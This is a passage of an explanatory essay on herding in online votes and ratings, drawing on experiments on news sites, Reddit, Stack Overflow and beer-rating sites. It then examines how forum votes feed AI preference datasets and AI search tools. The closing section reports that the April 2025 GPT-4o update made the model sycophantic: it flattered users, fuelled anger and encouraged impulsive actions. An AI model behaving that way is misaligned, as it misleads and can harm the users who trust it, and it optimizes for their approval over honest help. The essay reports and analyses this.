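Van de Rijt also tried a version in which people saw only the options that two randomly chosen predecessors had picked. If both had picked the same one, the program entered that choice automatically. This time the weaker option won two of the seven contests, with 54% and 55% of the choices, and was on course to lock in. Participants were no more easily influenced in this version, but they had fewer chances to choose the better option because its early unpopularity kept it off the screen.

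### Listening and liking

The same distinction explains much of what happened in Music Lab. A song gained a download only if someone clicked on its title and then liked it enough to keep it. Krumme and colleagues argue that the counts affected only whether people clicked.

To test this, they built a version of Pólya's urn in which a song's chance of being heard depends on its title, its position and its downloads so far. Once someone has heard the song, the chance that they download it is fixed at the rate from the independent condition, regardless of the download count. The model reproduced the ranked-list results closely, with a Gini coefficient of 0.52 against 0.51 in the experiment and an unpredictability of 1.2 points against 1.3. It fit the grid results slightly less closely.

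A good fit doesn't rule out some effect on liking, since a different model might fit just as well. But the raw totals from the grid experiment also suggest little effect. People who saw counts downloaded 30% of the songs they played, and people who didn't downloaded 29%. The gap was wider in the 2009 experiment, at 19% with counts and 14% without. High counts may have made songs sound better, or they may only have led people to better songs.

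If Krumme and colleagues are right, self-correction is less surprising. A bad song with a high count gets many listeners, but most of them don't download it, while a good song gains downloads when people try it. The counts can even help, because later participants don't have to pick blindly from 48 unknown titles. How a site orders its list then matters a great deal. In *Taming the Unpredictability of Cultural Markets with Social Influence*, Abeliuk, Berbeglia and colleagues report an experiment showing that social influence doesn't have to make a market unpredictable.

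### Opinions and estimates

An experiment with parallel worlds found the same sensitivity to early choices in politics. In this experiment by Macy and colleagues (2019), as Hashemi and colleagues describe it, chance differences among early participants led Democrats and Republicans to swap sides on policy issues from one world to another.

Questions with factual answers let researchers check whether social influence makes a group more or less accurate. Lorenz and colleagues (2011), in *How social influence can undermine the wisdom of crowd effect*, asked 144 students in Zurich, in groups of 12, questions about geography and crime statistics. Each student answered every question five times. Between answers, some groups saw the other members' estimates or their average, and others saw neither. Seeing other estimates made the answers more alike and the students more confident, but it did not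 make the group's overall estimate more accurate.

Becker, Brackbill and Centola (2017) got a better result in *Network dynamics of social influence in the wisdom of crowds*. They put 1,360 people online into groups of 40 and had them estimate each quantity three times. In some groups, everyone had the same small number of neighbors and saw those neighbors' average answer. These groups' average estimates became more accurate. In other groups, everyone saw the answer of one central person, and the group drifted toward that answer whether or not it was accurate.

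A small example shows how both results are possible. Suppose the true answer is 100 and three people guess 90, 120 and 180, for an average of 130. If they all move halfway to the average, their new answers are 110, 125 and 155. They agree more, but the average is still 130, and the true answer is now outside their range. If the person who said 90 keeps that answer while the other two move, the average falls to about 123. If the person who said 180 is central and the others move halfway toward 180, the average rises to 155.

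Becker and colleagues found that the people with the best first answers tended to revise them least, which pulled the average toward the truth. The shape of the network can't fully explain why Lorenz and colleagues got a different result, because nobody in their Zurich groups held a central position either. Those groups were smaller and fewer, so a modest improvement would have been harder to detect. The students also saw the whole group's answers or average, not those of a few neighbors.

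In both experiments, everyone answered every question and no answer could disappear down a list, so answers did not compete for attention as songs did in Music Lab. Becker and colleagues' result therefore suggests that exchanging judgments can help, but it is not evidence that showing a running score on a sorted page will help.

### From songs to side-by-side judgments

On a real website, a song or comment has only one history, so we can't tell from its final total whether people herded or honestly agreed. With parallel worlds, we can compare several histories of the same song. If it succeeds in one world and struggles in another, with similar people and an identical start, its qualities can't explain the difference. The independent condition helps detect errors that all eight worlds share, which comparing the worlds with each other would miss. For example, early listeners in every world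 might favor songs with catchy titles, and later listeners might then follow them.

Even the independent condition isn't a fully neutral baseline, because people in it also had to pick songs by title, which put a good song with a dull title at a disadvantage. Producing many separate histories is also expensive. The original Music Lab experiments had 14,341 participants but produced only 16 worlds with counts. Salganik and Watts estimated that paying everyone in those experiments and their 2009 follow-up $8 each would have cost about $138,000.

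Forum upvotes, with their visible scores and sorted pages, resemble the ranked-list experiment fairly closely. Comparing AI answers side by side is a different task, in which labelers normally see no count of other people's choices. Each comparison also records which answer lost, whereas Music Lab's download counts did not distinguish participants who skipped a song from those who hated it. Finally, some AI answers are wrong, and a labeler may be able to find this out by checking them, which isn't possible with songs.

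The biggest difference from Music Lab is that a labeler choosing between two answers has both on the screen. At least half of the Music Lab participants listened to no more than one of the 48 songs, so participants who didn't download a given song usually hadn't played it.

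## Evidence from live voting sites

Researchers can add one vote to randomly chosen items on a real website and leave the rest alone, since they can't restart the site repeatedly to see how its votes might have turned out. The two groups of items are equally good on average, so if one ends up with higher scores, the added vote is the reason. Later voters use the site as usual and don't know that an experiment is running.

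### One false vote on a news site

Muchnik, Aral and Taylor (2013), in *Social Influence Bias*, followed 101,281 comments on a news site for five months. They upvoted 4,049 of the comments when they appeared, downvoted 1,942 and left the other 95,290 alone. They added about twice as many upvotes as downvotes because the site's users also upvoted more often than they downvoted.

Glenski and Weninger (2016) point out in *Rating Effects on Social News Posts and Comments* that the site listed comments by age instead of score, so a false vote changed the number next to a comment without moving the comment on the page. That makes the experiment a fairly clean test of herding, like the grid version of Music Lab.

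A false upvote made the next person who saw the comment 32% more likely to upvote it, and it raised final ratings by 25% on average. To raise final ratings that much, the influence must have continued well beyond the next reader. Suppose 100 people see a comment and each normally has a 5% chance of upvoting it, so that it collects five upvotes on average. If the false vote swayed only the next reader, that reader's chance would rise to 6.6% and the average would rise to 5.016 upvotes, whereas a 25% increase would bring it to 6.25. According to MIT News, comments given a false upvote were also 30% more likely to reach a very high rating.

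False downvotes had no such lasting effect. Some readers added their own downvotes, but others upvoted the comments, apparently because they found the low score unfair. Taylor explains in a post on his personal website, *Science paper on Social Influence Bias*, that the two reactions canceled out in the long-run ratings. But with only 1,942 downvoted comments, the researchers could have missed a small effect.

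Readers could upvote, downvote or do nothing, so a false vote could raise a score by getting more people to vote, attracting a different kind of voter, or leading the same people to vote differently. The researchers could tell these apart because they observed the same users voting on many comments. Taylor reports little evidence that the false votes attracted a different kind of voter, such as people who upvote everything. But more people voted after either a false upvote or a false downvote, and the proportion of upvotes changed within groups of users. Taylor concludes that changed opinions explain at least a significant part of the effect.

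Higher turnout can raise a score even if nobody changes their mind. Suppose 1,000 people read a comment, and 50 upvote it while 10 downvote it, for a score of 40. If a false vote catches people's attention and the number of voters rises by 10%, in the same proportions, the comment gets 55 upvotes and 11 downvotes, and its score rises to 44. A false downvote that attracts attention would have the same effect, which may partly explain why false downvotes did so little harm on a site where most votes were positive. Duncan Watts, a Music Lab researcher, similarly told MIT News that the difference between upvotes and downvotes would be easier to explain if the site's comment threads had a positive bias overall, and he wondered whether other sites had the same bias.

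Muchnik and colleagues also found that herding depended on whether people were looking at the opinions of friends or enemies. According to Watts, friends stepped in to correct false downvotes.

The effect also varied by topic. Positive herding appeared under politics, culture and society, and business, but not under economics, IT, fun or general news. Matthew Jackson, an economist at Stanford, asked whether subjective or emotional topics are more prone to herding. That could explain the result for politics, but it's less clear why business would differ from economics. Chance may explain some of the variation, since the 4,049 upvoted comments across seven topics average fewer than 600 per topic, and samples that small can easily miss a real effect.

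### The same test on Reddit

Glenski and Weninger ran two similar experiments on Reddit between September 2013 and January 2014. Every two minutes, a program picked the newest post on the site and upvoted it, downvoted it or left it alone, with equal probability. Another program did the same with the newest comment on the top post in Reddit's list of rising posts. Both programs waited between zero and 60 minutes before voting. The programs recorded the scores four days later, and the researchers then subtracted the programs' votes.

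| | News-site comments | Reddit posts | Reddit comments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average final score after a false upvote | 25% higher | 11.02% higher | No significant gain |
| Average final score after a false downvote | No significant change | 5.15% lower | 37.4% lower |
| Does a vote move the item on the page? | No | Yes | Yes, relative to other replies at the same level |

The false upvote also made a post 7.9% more likely to reach a score of 1,000 and 24.6% more likely to reach 2,000. For comments, a false downvote cut the chance of a high score by 46.6%.

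The average is a poor summary of Reddit scores because a few very high scores can change it substantially. At least half of the posts finished with a score of 2 or less, while a few reached the thousands. Skewness, a measure of lopsidedness that is 0 for a symmetrical distribution, was 11.2 for the posts and 16.4 for the comments. If 99 posts finish with 2 points each and one finishes with 3,000, the average is about 32. Raising the top score to 3,300 increases the average by 9%, even though the other 99 scores stay the same.

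*Random Voting Effects in Social-Digital Spaces* (Glenski, Johnston and Weninger, 2015) reports that false upvotes on posts left the median score at 2, so the 11.02% gain came mostly from posts that were already doing well. False downvotes lowered the median from 2 to 1 but didn't reduce a post's chance of becoming very popular.

The t-test, the most common test for a difference between two groups, compares averages, so a few huge scores can distort its result. Glenski and Weninger tried removing the top 1% of scores, which reduced the skewness of post scores to 6.5. They also tried taking logarithms, which shrink large scores but are undefined for scores of zero or below. Neither fix brought the data anywhere near a normal distribution, so they relied more on two tests that don't use averages.

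The Mann–Whitney test ranks all the scores and checks whether one group's scores tend to rank higher. The Kolmogorov–Smirnov test compares the share of each group that finished at or below every possible score, and takes the largest gap between the two shares. Compared with the control group, that gap was 8 percentage points for the upvoted posts and 11 for the downvoted posts. With about 31,000 posts in each group, chance would almost never produce gaps that large.

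All of these methods agree for posts, but not for comments. Upvoted comments did not have a significantly higher average score than the control group, even without the top 1%, but both of the other tests found a difference between the two groups. The differences were smaller than for posts, at about 2 to 6 percentage points depending on the delay. Most comments on Reddit never get any votes, so a false upvote may have slightly changed the results for many comments without moving the average.

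The comment experiment has a bigger problem. The paper gives its sample size as 128,316 in the text and 96,486 in a table. The larger figure probably counts the downvoted comments twice, since the difference is exactly their number, 31,830. But the groups in the table are also uneven, with 35,704 upvoted comments, 31,830 downvoted comments and 28,952 in the control group. If every comment had the same chance of joining each group, all three should be within a few hundred of 32,162, as the three groups of posts are all close to 31,006. Something other than chance must have affected which comments entered the sample or stayed in it, and it may also have made the groups different in quality. The 37.4% drop is therefore less trustworthy than the smaller effects on posts.

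### Why downvotes did lasting harm on Reddit

People can correct a false downvote only if they see the item. On the news site, a downvoted comment kept its place among comments of the same age, so friends and other readers could still find it. Reddit moved downvoted comments lower and showed only the top 200 comments by default. Glenski and Weninger think a single downvote may have been enough to push a comment out of view in a long thread. Similarly, in Van de Rijt's experiment with pairs of options, the weaker option could keep its lead only in the version where an unpopular option might not appear on the screen.

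Glenski and Weninger also attribute most of the gain for upvoted posts to visibility. If they are right, much of the 11.02% is a position effect rather than herding. The experiment can't separate the two effects, and the researchers did not record where each comment appeared on the page.

Ranking alone doesn't obviously explain why upvotes failed to raise the average comment's score, but the way the program chose comments probably does. It picked new comments on posts that were just becoming popular. These posts usually had fewer than 200 comments, so most were visible from the start. Some of the chosen comments were also replies to prominent ones. An upvote can do little for a comment that is already visible, but a downvote can hide it.

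The news site also had a network of friends, whereas on Reddit more than 99.9% of comments were replies to someone the writer had never replied to before. A Reddit commenter therefore had few friends to cancel a false downvote.

Some other differences between the studies matter less. Glenski and Weninger delayed many of their votes, while Muchnik and colleagues voted immediately, but Reddit downvotes cast without delay also lowered scores. Delay did matter for upvotes on comments, which no longer had a clear effect after an hour's delay. The difference between posts and comments can't explain the disagreement either, because scores fell further for Reddit's comments than for its posts. Sample size might account for some of it. With 1,942 downvoted comments, Muchnik and colleagues could easily have missed a 5% drop in scores, but a 37% drop would have been hard to miss.

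Score-based ranking is the most plausible explanation, but comparing two sites that differ in so many ways can't confirm it. A better test would vary both the false vote and the order of the list on the same site.

Results also varied within Reddit. Among 500 of its most active forums, a false upvote had a significant effect on posts in 22%, and a false downvote had one in 21.6%. Both had significant effects in only 5.4% of forums, close to the 4.8% or so expected by chance if the two kinds of sensitivity were unrelated, so there was little evidence that some communities are generally more prone to follow votes than others.

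### Newer experiments

Stack Overflow, a question-and-answer site for programmers, also shows each post's score and uses it in ranking. In *Good Question!*, Wachs, Röseler and colleagues (2026) gave randomly chosen new questions there one or two anonymous upvotes in 2022, the first within six hours. Their final sample had 22,856 questions, each from a different user, and about 6,700 of them had received these upvotes.

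The upvotes made questions more visible, as intended. Over four weeks, upvoted questions got an average of about 87 views, compared with 75 for the control group, and 65% of them received a new answer, compared with 56% of the control group. But they did not attract more upvotes. Excluding the researchers' own votes, scores rose by an average of 0.07 points in the control group and by 0.009 points less in the upvoted group.

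This is the closest thing to a recent replication of the Reddit experiment. It found no herding, but it doesn't rule out an effect as large as the one on Reddit posts. Questions on Stack Overflow get so few votes that the margin of error, from 0.034 points fewer to 0.016 points more, still allows for an increase of more than a fifth over the control group's 0.07.

Every upvoted question in the study had received at least one extra vote, yet after four weeks the average score in that group was only 0.22 points higher than in the control group. If many of the false votes disappeared or never counted, later readers had less to follow than the researchers intended.

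Wachs and colleagues mainly studied how upvotes affect the people who receive them. Users whose questions got a false upvote were 6.3% more likely to ask another question within four weeks and 12.9% more likely to answer someone else's. Early votes can therefore change a site's content even if no later voter copies them, because they affect who keeps posting.

People don't always follow the reactions they see. *The Influence of the Vocal Few* (Donati and Song, 2026) randomly varied the comments under a racial justice organization's Facebook posts, which reached around a million American users. Supportive comments had little effect, but opposing comments increased reactions, comments and link clicks by 15% to 43% compared with no comments. In a separate survey experiment, similar opposing comments made people's attitudes less progressive and reduced their donations to the organization, so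 more engagement did not mean more support. The results don't transfer directly to votes, because comments contain arguments as well as approval or disapproval, but they show that a count of clicks or reactions can rise because people disagree.

### Do larger head starts help more?

If one false vote raises a score by 11% or 25%, it matters how much further someone with a hundred fake accounts could push it. Van de Rijt, Kang and colleagues (2014) tested how much a larger push helps in *Field experiments of success-breeds-success dynamics*. They ran experiments on four sites, listed in Healy's *success breeds success up to a point* (2014): Kickstarter (crowdfunding), Epinions (product reviews), Wikipedia and Change.org (petitions). They gave randomly chosen users an early success, such as money for a Kickstarter project, an award for a Wikipedia editor or a favorable rating for an Epinions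 review.

Early success generally led to more success, but with diminishing returns. *Success really does breed success, unique online experiments find* (2014), a university press release, reports that giving projects twice as much money did not make them twice as successful. Soong Moon Kang, one of the researchers, said the initial boost is what matters, and that it helps most when the recipient starts with very little.

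This makes sense if people use the first donation mainly as a sign that somebody has looked at a project and found it worthwhile, since a second donation adds less information. Similarly, on Stack Overflow, questions with two false upvotes were no more likely to get an answer than questions with one, although the second vote brought a few more views.

Petitions were the exception in the original study. The researchers added 12 signatures to 100 of 200 petitions, kept the rest as controls, and found no significant effect on how often people signed. Petitions vary enormously in appeal, so 200 may have been too few to detect one. Van de Rijt, Akin and colleagues later repeated the experiment with 400 petitions that they wrote themselves and kept very similar. They also varied the number of signatures added over a wider range, and the number of later signatures rose steadily with the number added.

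That result is consistent with diminishing returns, because an effect can keep rising while each addition does less. For example, gifts of 10, 20 and 40 signatures might bring in 6, 9 and 11 more. Someone who wants to manipulate a score can still gain by adding votes, but gains most per vote from the first few.

It's harder to say how long a head start lasts. *Reinforcement generates systematic differences without heterogeneity* describes the early successes in the 2014 experiments as multiplying later success rates by a factor that stayed mostly stable. Pólya's urn predicts this pattern, whereas the mixed model predicts a fading advantage. Van de Rijt's own later experiment with wallpapers and movie stars did show fading, but participants in that experiment had to choose between two options on the screen. Nobody has to look at a Kickstarter project without backers, so a project that didn't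 receive an early gift may never get the chance to catch up.

### The same item, started twice

People often submit the same link to Reddit more than once, which gives some items a second start without any help from researchers. According to *Quantifying Voter Biases in Online Platforms* (Dev, Karahalios and Sundaram, 2019), Eric Gilbert found that users had overlooked 52% of the most popular links the first time someone posted them. The links were the same each time, though a different title or a better time of day may explain some of the later successes.

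*When Sheep Shop* (Lederrey and West, 2018) makes a more careful comparison using beer ratings. BeerAdvocate and RateBeer are large websites where enthusiasts rate beers from 1 to 5, and both show the current average and the latest ratings on each beer's page. The researchers looked for beers whose first rating was very high on one site and very low on the other. If people follow earlier ratings, the same beer should get higher later ratings on the site where it started high. This is a natural experiment because chance, not a researcher, decides which site gives the beer the high first rating.

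The researchers matched beers by comparing brewery names and then beer names within each brewery, and they required the brewery's location and the beer's alcohol content to be the same. All 500 matches they checked by hand were correct. Because BeerAdvocate's users gave higher ratings, and ratings on both sites rose gradually over the years, they converted each rating to the number of standard deviations above or below its site's average for that year.

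The researchers counted a first rating as high if it was in the top 15% of first ratings on its site and low if it was in the bottom 15%. Of the 12,890 matched beers with at least five ratings on each site, 254 had a high first rating on one site and a low one on the other. They dropped 22 of these at random so that each site had the high first rating for half of the remaining 232. The second rating was about half a standard deviation higher on the site with the high first rating, and the researchers describe the effect as roughly constant over the first five ratings. For the larger groups of beers, where one first rating was high or low and the other was in the middle, the second ratings differed by about a quarter of a standard deviation.

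The lucky start also improved a beer's rank. When ranked by their second ratings, the 232 beers averaged the 61st percentile on the site with the high first rating and the 43rd on the other. By the fifth rating, the gap had fallen from 18 percentile points to 10. The ratings also seem to have converged slightly. The two sites' fifth ratings differed by 0.36 standard deviations when the high first rating was on BeerAdvocate and by 0.29 when it was on RateBeer.

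Among beers with at least 20 ratings, the long-term average was still 0.28 standard deviations higher on the site where the first rating was higher. Part of that gap exists because the average includes the first rating. If the two first ratings were three standard deviations apart, they would add 0.15 standard deviations to the gap for a beer with 20 ratings, even if nobody had copied anyone, but only 0.015 for a beer with 200.

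Simple copying doesn't fully explain how long the effect lasted. If the first ratings are three standard deviations apart and every later rater moves a sixth of the way toward the current average, the second ratings will differ by 0.5 standard deviations, as they did in the data. But the first rating makes up less of the average as more ratings come in, so the fifth ratings should differ by only about 0.17, which is about half the actual difference.

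Raters may pay more attention to early reviews than this model allows, or the users of the two sites may have different tastes. If RateBeer's users like dark beers more, a dark beer will tend to get a high first rating and high later ratings there, even without herding. Lederrey and West checked for this by comparing beer styles and countries of origin. In the larger groups, the high ratings were split fairly evenly between the sites. The group with the most extreme differences was too small to rule out a difference in tastes. For example, all five Russian imperial stouts in it had their high first rating on RateBeer. Herding is still the most likely explanation for at least some of the effect, because the effect also appeared in the larger, better-balanced groups.

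The beer raters tended to give lower ratings after a low first rating, even though each could have pulled the average up a little. Readers of the news site, by contrast, cancelled out a bad start.

### Separating early votes from quality on Stack Exchange

Most voting records come from sites where nobody experimented by adding false votes or restarting the voting. Answers with many early votes usually get many later ones too, but this may just be because they are good answers. Dev and colleagues tried to remove the influence of quality from the records of three Stack Exchange sites, which cover English usage, mathematics and computer problems and had about 1.9 million answers in total.

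Dev and colleagues used a method that economists apply when they can't run an experiment. It requires an instrumental variable, which here must change the number of early votes but have no other connection to the later ones. Dev and colleagues chose the time between the question and the answer, along with the answer's place in the order of arrival. An answer that arrives first has more time to collect early votes, whether or not it's good.

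Suppose quick answers get four more early votes than slow answers, and two more later votes. If speed affects later votes only through early votes, each early vote must have brought in half a later vote. Directly comparing answers with many and few early votes might suggest that each early vote brings in a whole later vote, because good answers get more votes in both periods.

The actual calculation is more complicated because early votes also move an answer up the page. The researchers needed two instruments to separate the effect of the votes from the effect of position. They first predicted each answer's early votes and position from its timing, then used only those predictions to explain its later votes. They defined the early period as the time a question's answers took to collect a certain share of all their votes, and tried shares from 5% to 30%.

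An ordinary regression overestimated the effect of early votes by a factor of 1.8 to 2.3, so about half of what looked like herding probably reflected the quality of the answers. It also underestimated the effect of an answer's position at the end of the early period, by a factor of up to 1.9. That fits the pattern on Reddit and in Music Lab, where a large part of an early vote's effect came from moving an item up the list. Dev and colleagues also cite an experiment by Hogg and colleagues in which visible signs of other people's approval affected an item's popularity about half as much as its position or its content did.

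These estimates are valid only if the instruments are unrelated to answer quality. Timing could be related to quality, however, because an answer may be quick when the question is easy or an expert happens to be online, and a late answerer can read the earlier answers and improve on them. The researchers adjusted for the answerer's reputation to reduce this problem, but they admit that reputation doesn't fully capture expertise. No statistical test can show that the remaining connection is harmless.

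They studied the effect of reputation on votes in a similar way, using the popularity of the questions a user had previously answered. Answering a popular question brings more votes and therefore more reputation, but a question's popularity is only weakly related to how good its answerers are. Reputation scores had only a small effect on the votes for a new answer. Gold badges, the rarest of the site's awards, had a large effect, which the ordinary regression underestimated by a factor of 1.6 to 2.2.

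The badge result is surprising. Skilled people earn more badges and also write better answers, so an ordinary regression should exaggerate the effect of badges rather than understate it. People who choose popular questions may do so repeatedly, which would bring them both badges and votes. Dev and colleagues adjusted for the popularity of the current question, but a rough adjustment could leave some of the effect of this habit in the estimate.

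None of these methods shows what the scores would have been if everyone had voted independently. Maria Glenski and colleagues came closer with GuessTheKarma, an online game in which people compared 400 pairs of images without seeing their scores or positions on Reddit. According to Dev and colleagues, the images' Reddit scores did not predict the players' preferences very well. The players may have had different tastes from the original voters, but they had both images in front of them, which Reddit's voters usually don't.

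## Training data from community upvotes and product ratings

The Stanford Human Preferences Dataset (SHP), released in 2023, turns Reddit scores into training labels. An early comment has more time to collect votes, so it can outscore a better comment that arrives late. To account for this, SHP includes a pair of comments only if the one with the higher score was also posted later. That comment got more votes in less time, so SHP labels it as the one readers preferred.

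Suppose that in the bolt thread, one person posts the oil answer at 9:00 and another posts the heat answer at 9:20. The oil answer ends up with a score of 12 and the heat answer with 40. SHP would include this pair and label the heat answer as preferred, because it scored higher despite being posted later. If the heat answer had been posted at 9:00 and the oil answer at 9:20, with the same scores, SHP would leave the pair out even if the heat answer was better, because its lead might come from the extra 20 minutes.

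The dataset card, the page that documents SHP, contains two contradictory versions of this rule. The introduction matches the example above, but the list of selection criteria requires that the preferred comment "was written no later than" the other one. The definitions of the data fields show that the list has the order backwards. One field records how many seconds after the less preferred comment the preferred one appeared, and its value is never negative, so the preferred comment is newer unless both appeared in the same second.

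Both comments also need a score of at least 2. Reddit scores start at 1, so this excludes comments that nobody upvoted. It also excludes some of the comments most harmed by chance, such as a good one that an early downvote pushed out of view.

### What the time rule leaves in

The time rule removes the older comment's head start in exposure, but the newer comment can still benefit from displayed scores and sorting as soon as it has a vote. Suppose the two bolt answers are equally good and the heat answer is posted two seconds after the oil answer. The first reader happens to upvote the heat answer, which moves to the top with a visible lead. Later readers raise its score to 40, while the oil answer reaches 12, and SHP would accept this pair too.

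The two comments in the dataset card's example were also posted two seconds apart. Someone asked how to take raspberries apart into individual seeds. The preferred comment, with a score of 340, suggests an enzyme, while the other, with 166, is about how raspberry stains fade. Readers may have had good reasons for their choice, but the older comment had almost no head start, so the time rule adds no evidence beyond the scores.

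SHP's creators warn about herding, citing Muchnik and colleagues, and add that it's unclear whether a high score shifts a user's preference temporarily or permanently. They caution that a model trained on SHP may not generalize to settings where people vote without seeing the scores.

In March 2023, the user rayhou asked the maintainers how they had dealt with Reddit's sorting (*Is sorting method considered during data collection?*). They replied that they had filtered by time for this reason. They argued that a newer comment that ends up ahead must have overcome the older one's advantages at some point, even if it later gained the same advantages. They conceded that earlier voters have more influence, but maintained that "the direction of the collective preference is valid".

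Their argument works when the older comment already has a lead. Suppose the oil comment has 12 points and the top position when the heat comment is posted. The heat comment starts further down the page with a lower score, so if it ends up ahead, that is better evidence of quality than if the two had started even. But when two comments are posted seconds apart, the newer one has no lead to overcome.

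The argument can fail even when the gap is long. According to rayhou, Reddit's default order depends on the ratio of upvotes to downvotes. If so, a new comment with 10 upvotes and no downvotes could appear above an older one with 25 upvotes and 10 downvotes while its score was still lower, at 11 against 16. SHP records the time gap for every pair, so researchers could check how much this matters by testing whether independent raters agree more often with the labels of long-gap pairs.

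The maintainers also argued that the problem is small in practice by comparing SHP with HH-RLHF, Anthropic's dataset of individual people's judgments of AI-written answers. In both datasets, about half of the labels favor the first answer, and models trained on each dataset predict its labels about equally well. The even split is not evidence for their claim, because SHP's creators randomized which comment came first. The models' similar accuracy does show that the labels aren't purely random, since no model could predict random labels. But herding can amplify early readers' tastes, such as a liking for confident answers, and that can make the labels easier to predict than independent votes would be.

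A better test is to ask people who haven't seen the scores. In *GuessTheKarma*, Glenski, Stoddard and colleagues (2018) used their image game to collect 20,674 such judgments, about 50 for each pair. (SHP's creators credit Stoddard with pointing out the herding problem to them.) In 68% of the pairs, most players preferred the image with the higher Reddit score. That is better than the 50% expected from guessing, but the scores still disagreed with the majority of players on almost a third of the pairs.

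Some of those mismatches were near ties, where another 50 players might have chosen the other image. But even for the pairs players agreed on most, Reddit's scores matched their choice only about 75% of the time. SHP might do better because it has a time rule and compares comments within one thread, whereas the images came from separate posts. Differences in taste may also explain some of the mismatches, since many of the players came from a forum about games.

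### Keeping only large leads

SHP's creators suggest training only on pairs with a large score ratio, such as those where the preferred comment has at least twice the other's score. They reason that noise in the voting is less likely to have reversed the order when the gap is larger. They tried this on a cooking forum, using pairs with a ratio of 2 or more and at most five pairs from each post. The resulting model had less training data but was better at predicting the labels of new pairs with ratios below 3.5.

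But the labels of those new pairs also came from Reddit scores. The test shows that a model trained on pairs with large score leads is better at predicting Reddit scores. It doesn't show whether the model is better at predicting what people would choose independently.

Herding can also produce large ratios by itself. Suppose 52 people vote on two equally good answers. If they choose at random without seeing the scores, one answer will end up with at least twice the other's score in about 2% of threads. If they copy earlier voters in proportion to the scores, as in Pólya's urn, this will happen in about 68% of threads. Real readers fall in between. So when two answers are equally good, keeping only large ratios selects the threads with the most herding.

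When one answer really is better, herding will more often exaggerate its lead than reverse it, so a large ratio is a fairly good sign that the label is right. Glenski and colleagues' image game supports this. When an image from the top 5% of its forum was paired with one from the bottom half, most players preferred the higher-scoring image in almost 90% of cases. Score differences within the top quarter meant little. The researchers had few pairs with very large gaps, though, and a large ratio doesn't always mean a large percentile gap, since scores of 400 and 200 might both be near the top of a forum.

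A ratio also doesn't reflect how many people voted. Scores of 4 and 2 have the same ratio as 400 and 200, but the smaller pair can come from three upvotes for the winner and one for the loser. Four people voting at random have a 50% chance of splitting three to one, either way. Requiring a minimum number of votes would remove many of these accidents, but not the lopsided scores that herding produces in busy threads. The ratio filter probably makes labels more accurate on average, but it doesn't remove herding, so a ratio of 10 isn't reliable evidence that people strongly preferred the winner.

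### From Stack Exchange votes to paid judgments

Anthropic had used forum votes before SHP existed. Askell and colleagues (2021), in *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment*, built 1.1 million training pairs from Reddit and 5.8 million from Stack Exchange. For Reddit, they labeled whichever comment had more upvotes as better. For Stack Exchange, they gave each answer a score of

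log₂(1 + upvotes), rounded to the nearest whole number, plus 1 if the person who asked the question accepted the answer

Answers with a negative vote total got a score of −1. The researchers then paired answers to the same question that had different scores. Because of the logarithm, each additional point takes roughly twice as many upvotes, which keeps very popular answers from getting extremely high scores. Because scores are rounded, an answer with 10 upvotes scores 3, while answers with 11 and 21 upvotes both score 4. The researchers could therefore pair the answers with 10 and 11 upvotes and label the second one better, but they could pair the answers with 11 and 21 upvotes only if the questioner had accepted one of them.

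They describe no rule to account for when answers were posted, so early answers kept their advantage. Stack Exchange also sorts answers by their votes so far, and Dev and colleagues found that both early votes and an answer's position on the page affected its later votes.

Askell and colleagues used this data only in the first of two training stages. They trained a reward model on votes and on Wikipedia edits that reversed vandalism, then on a much smaller set of examples for the target task. The first stage helped large models most when the second stage used only 500 pairs, and less when it used 5,000.

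The warm-up also worked better when the researchers split each pair into two examples, with the winner labeled good and the loser labeled bad, instead of teaching the model to rank them. This improved accuracy by an average of about 5 percentage points when the model was later trained on 500 pairs, and by 2 points with 5,000. They suggest that a model that has learned one ranking must partly unlearn it when the next task ranks things differently. If they are right, later training can also overwrite some of what a model learned from herded votes, but they didn't test this.

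*SHP-2* later extended the Stanford dataset to 4.8 million preferences in 129 subject areas, using data from Reddit and Stack Exchange. The list *awesome llm human preference datasets* includes a Stack Exchange dataset from the AI company Hugging Face, with 10 million questions that each have at least two answers.

Forum votes no longer seem to be a main source of preference data for leading models. Lambert writes that professional workforces now produce the datasets for the most popular models. Many newer teams use feedback from AI models instead, and some products collect ratings from their users. But he calls data collection one of the most opaque parts of the process. As of 2026, no open model had been released with fully open human preference data and an account of how it was collected, so a developer could be training on forum votes without outsiders knowing.

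Some researchers now combine Reddit content with paid judgments. *CommunityBench* (2026) tests how well models represent particular communities. Its three annotators independently judged which response in a pair better fit a written profile of the community.

### Votes that decide what an AI tool quotes

Forum votes can shape AI answers without entering the training data. Reddit Answers, Reddit's AI search tool, finds posts and comments related to a question and combines them into one response with quotations. Goyal, Wang and Chandrasekharan (2026), in *The Wisdom of the Loudest*, sent it 10,000 questions based on real posts from 20 advice forums. They asked each question three times, collected the complete threads behind the answers, and compared the comments the tool selected with others from the same thread.

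The selected comments had a median score percentile of 91 within their threads, compared with 45 for the rest. An increase of one standard deviation in score percentile multiplied a comment's odds of selection by 2.88, with other features such as length and age held constant. That would raise a 10% chance of selection to about 24%.

The tool also favored early comments. The comments it selected had appeared a median of 1.2 hours after the post, compared with 5.9 hours for the others. Only 0.53% of the selected comments had a score of zero or less, compared with 5.1% of all comments. An early downvote that pushes a comment down on Reddit may therefore also keep it out of the AI's answer.

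High-scoring comments may be better answers, and the researchers had no direct measure of how well each comment answered the question. The association with score remained when they looked only at direct replies to the post and when they estimated how much an unmeasured factor could matter. But they studied the tool from outside, so they couldn't tell whether it uses the score itself or something correlated with it. In either case, the tool's answers favor comments that may be prominent partly because of early votes.

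The tool may also influence votes. Each quotation links to its source, so a selected comment could gain readers and then votes, which would make the tool more likely to select it again. Testing this would take a longer study, because Goyal and colleagues left only about five hours between their rounds of questions.

### Thumbs-up ratings and the GPT-4o update

ChatGPT users don't see each other's thumbs-up ratings, so they can't herd in the ordinary way, by copying them. But ratings can change the model, and everyone then rates answers from the changed model.

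On April 24 and 25, 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, one of the models in ChatGPT, that made it noticeably more sycophantic. The model flattered users, validated their doubts, fueled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. The update added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, along with changes involving the model's memory of past conversations and fresher data. OpenAI believes these changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check. It also said that user feedback can sometimes favor agreeable answers.

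OpenAI had tested the update before releasing it. Its automated evaluations generally looked good, and in a small trial that measured thumbs ratings, side-by-side choices and usage patterns, users seemed to like the new version. Some expert testers said it felt slightly off, but OpenAI sided with the users. If users reward agreeable answers, a test based on their approval will tend to favor the same answers that the training did.

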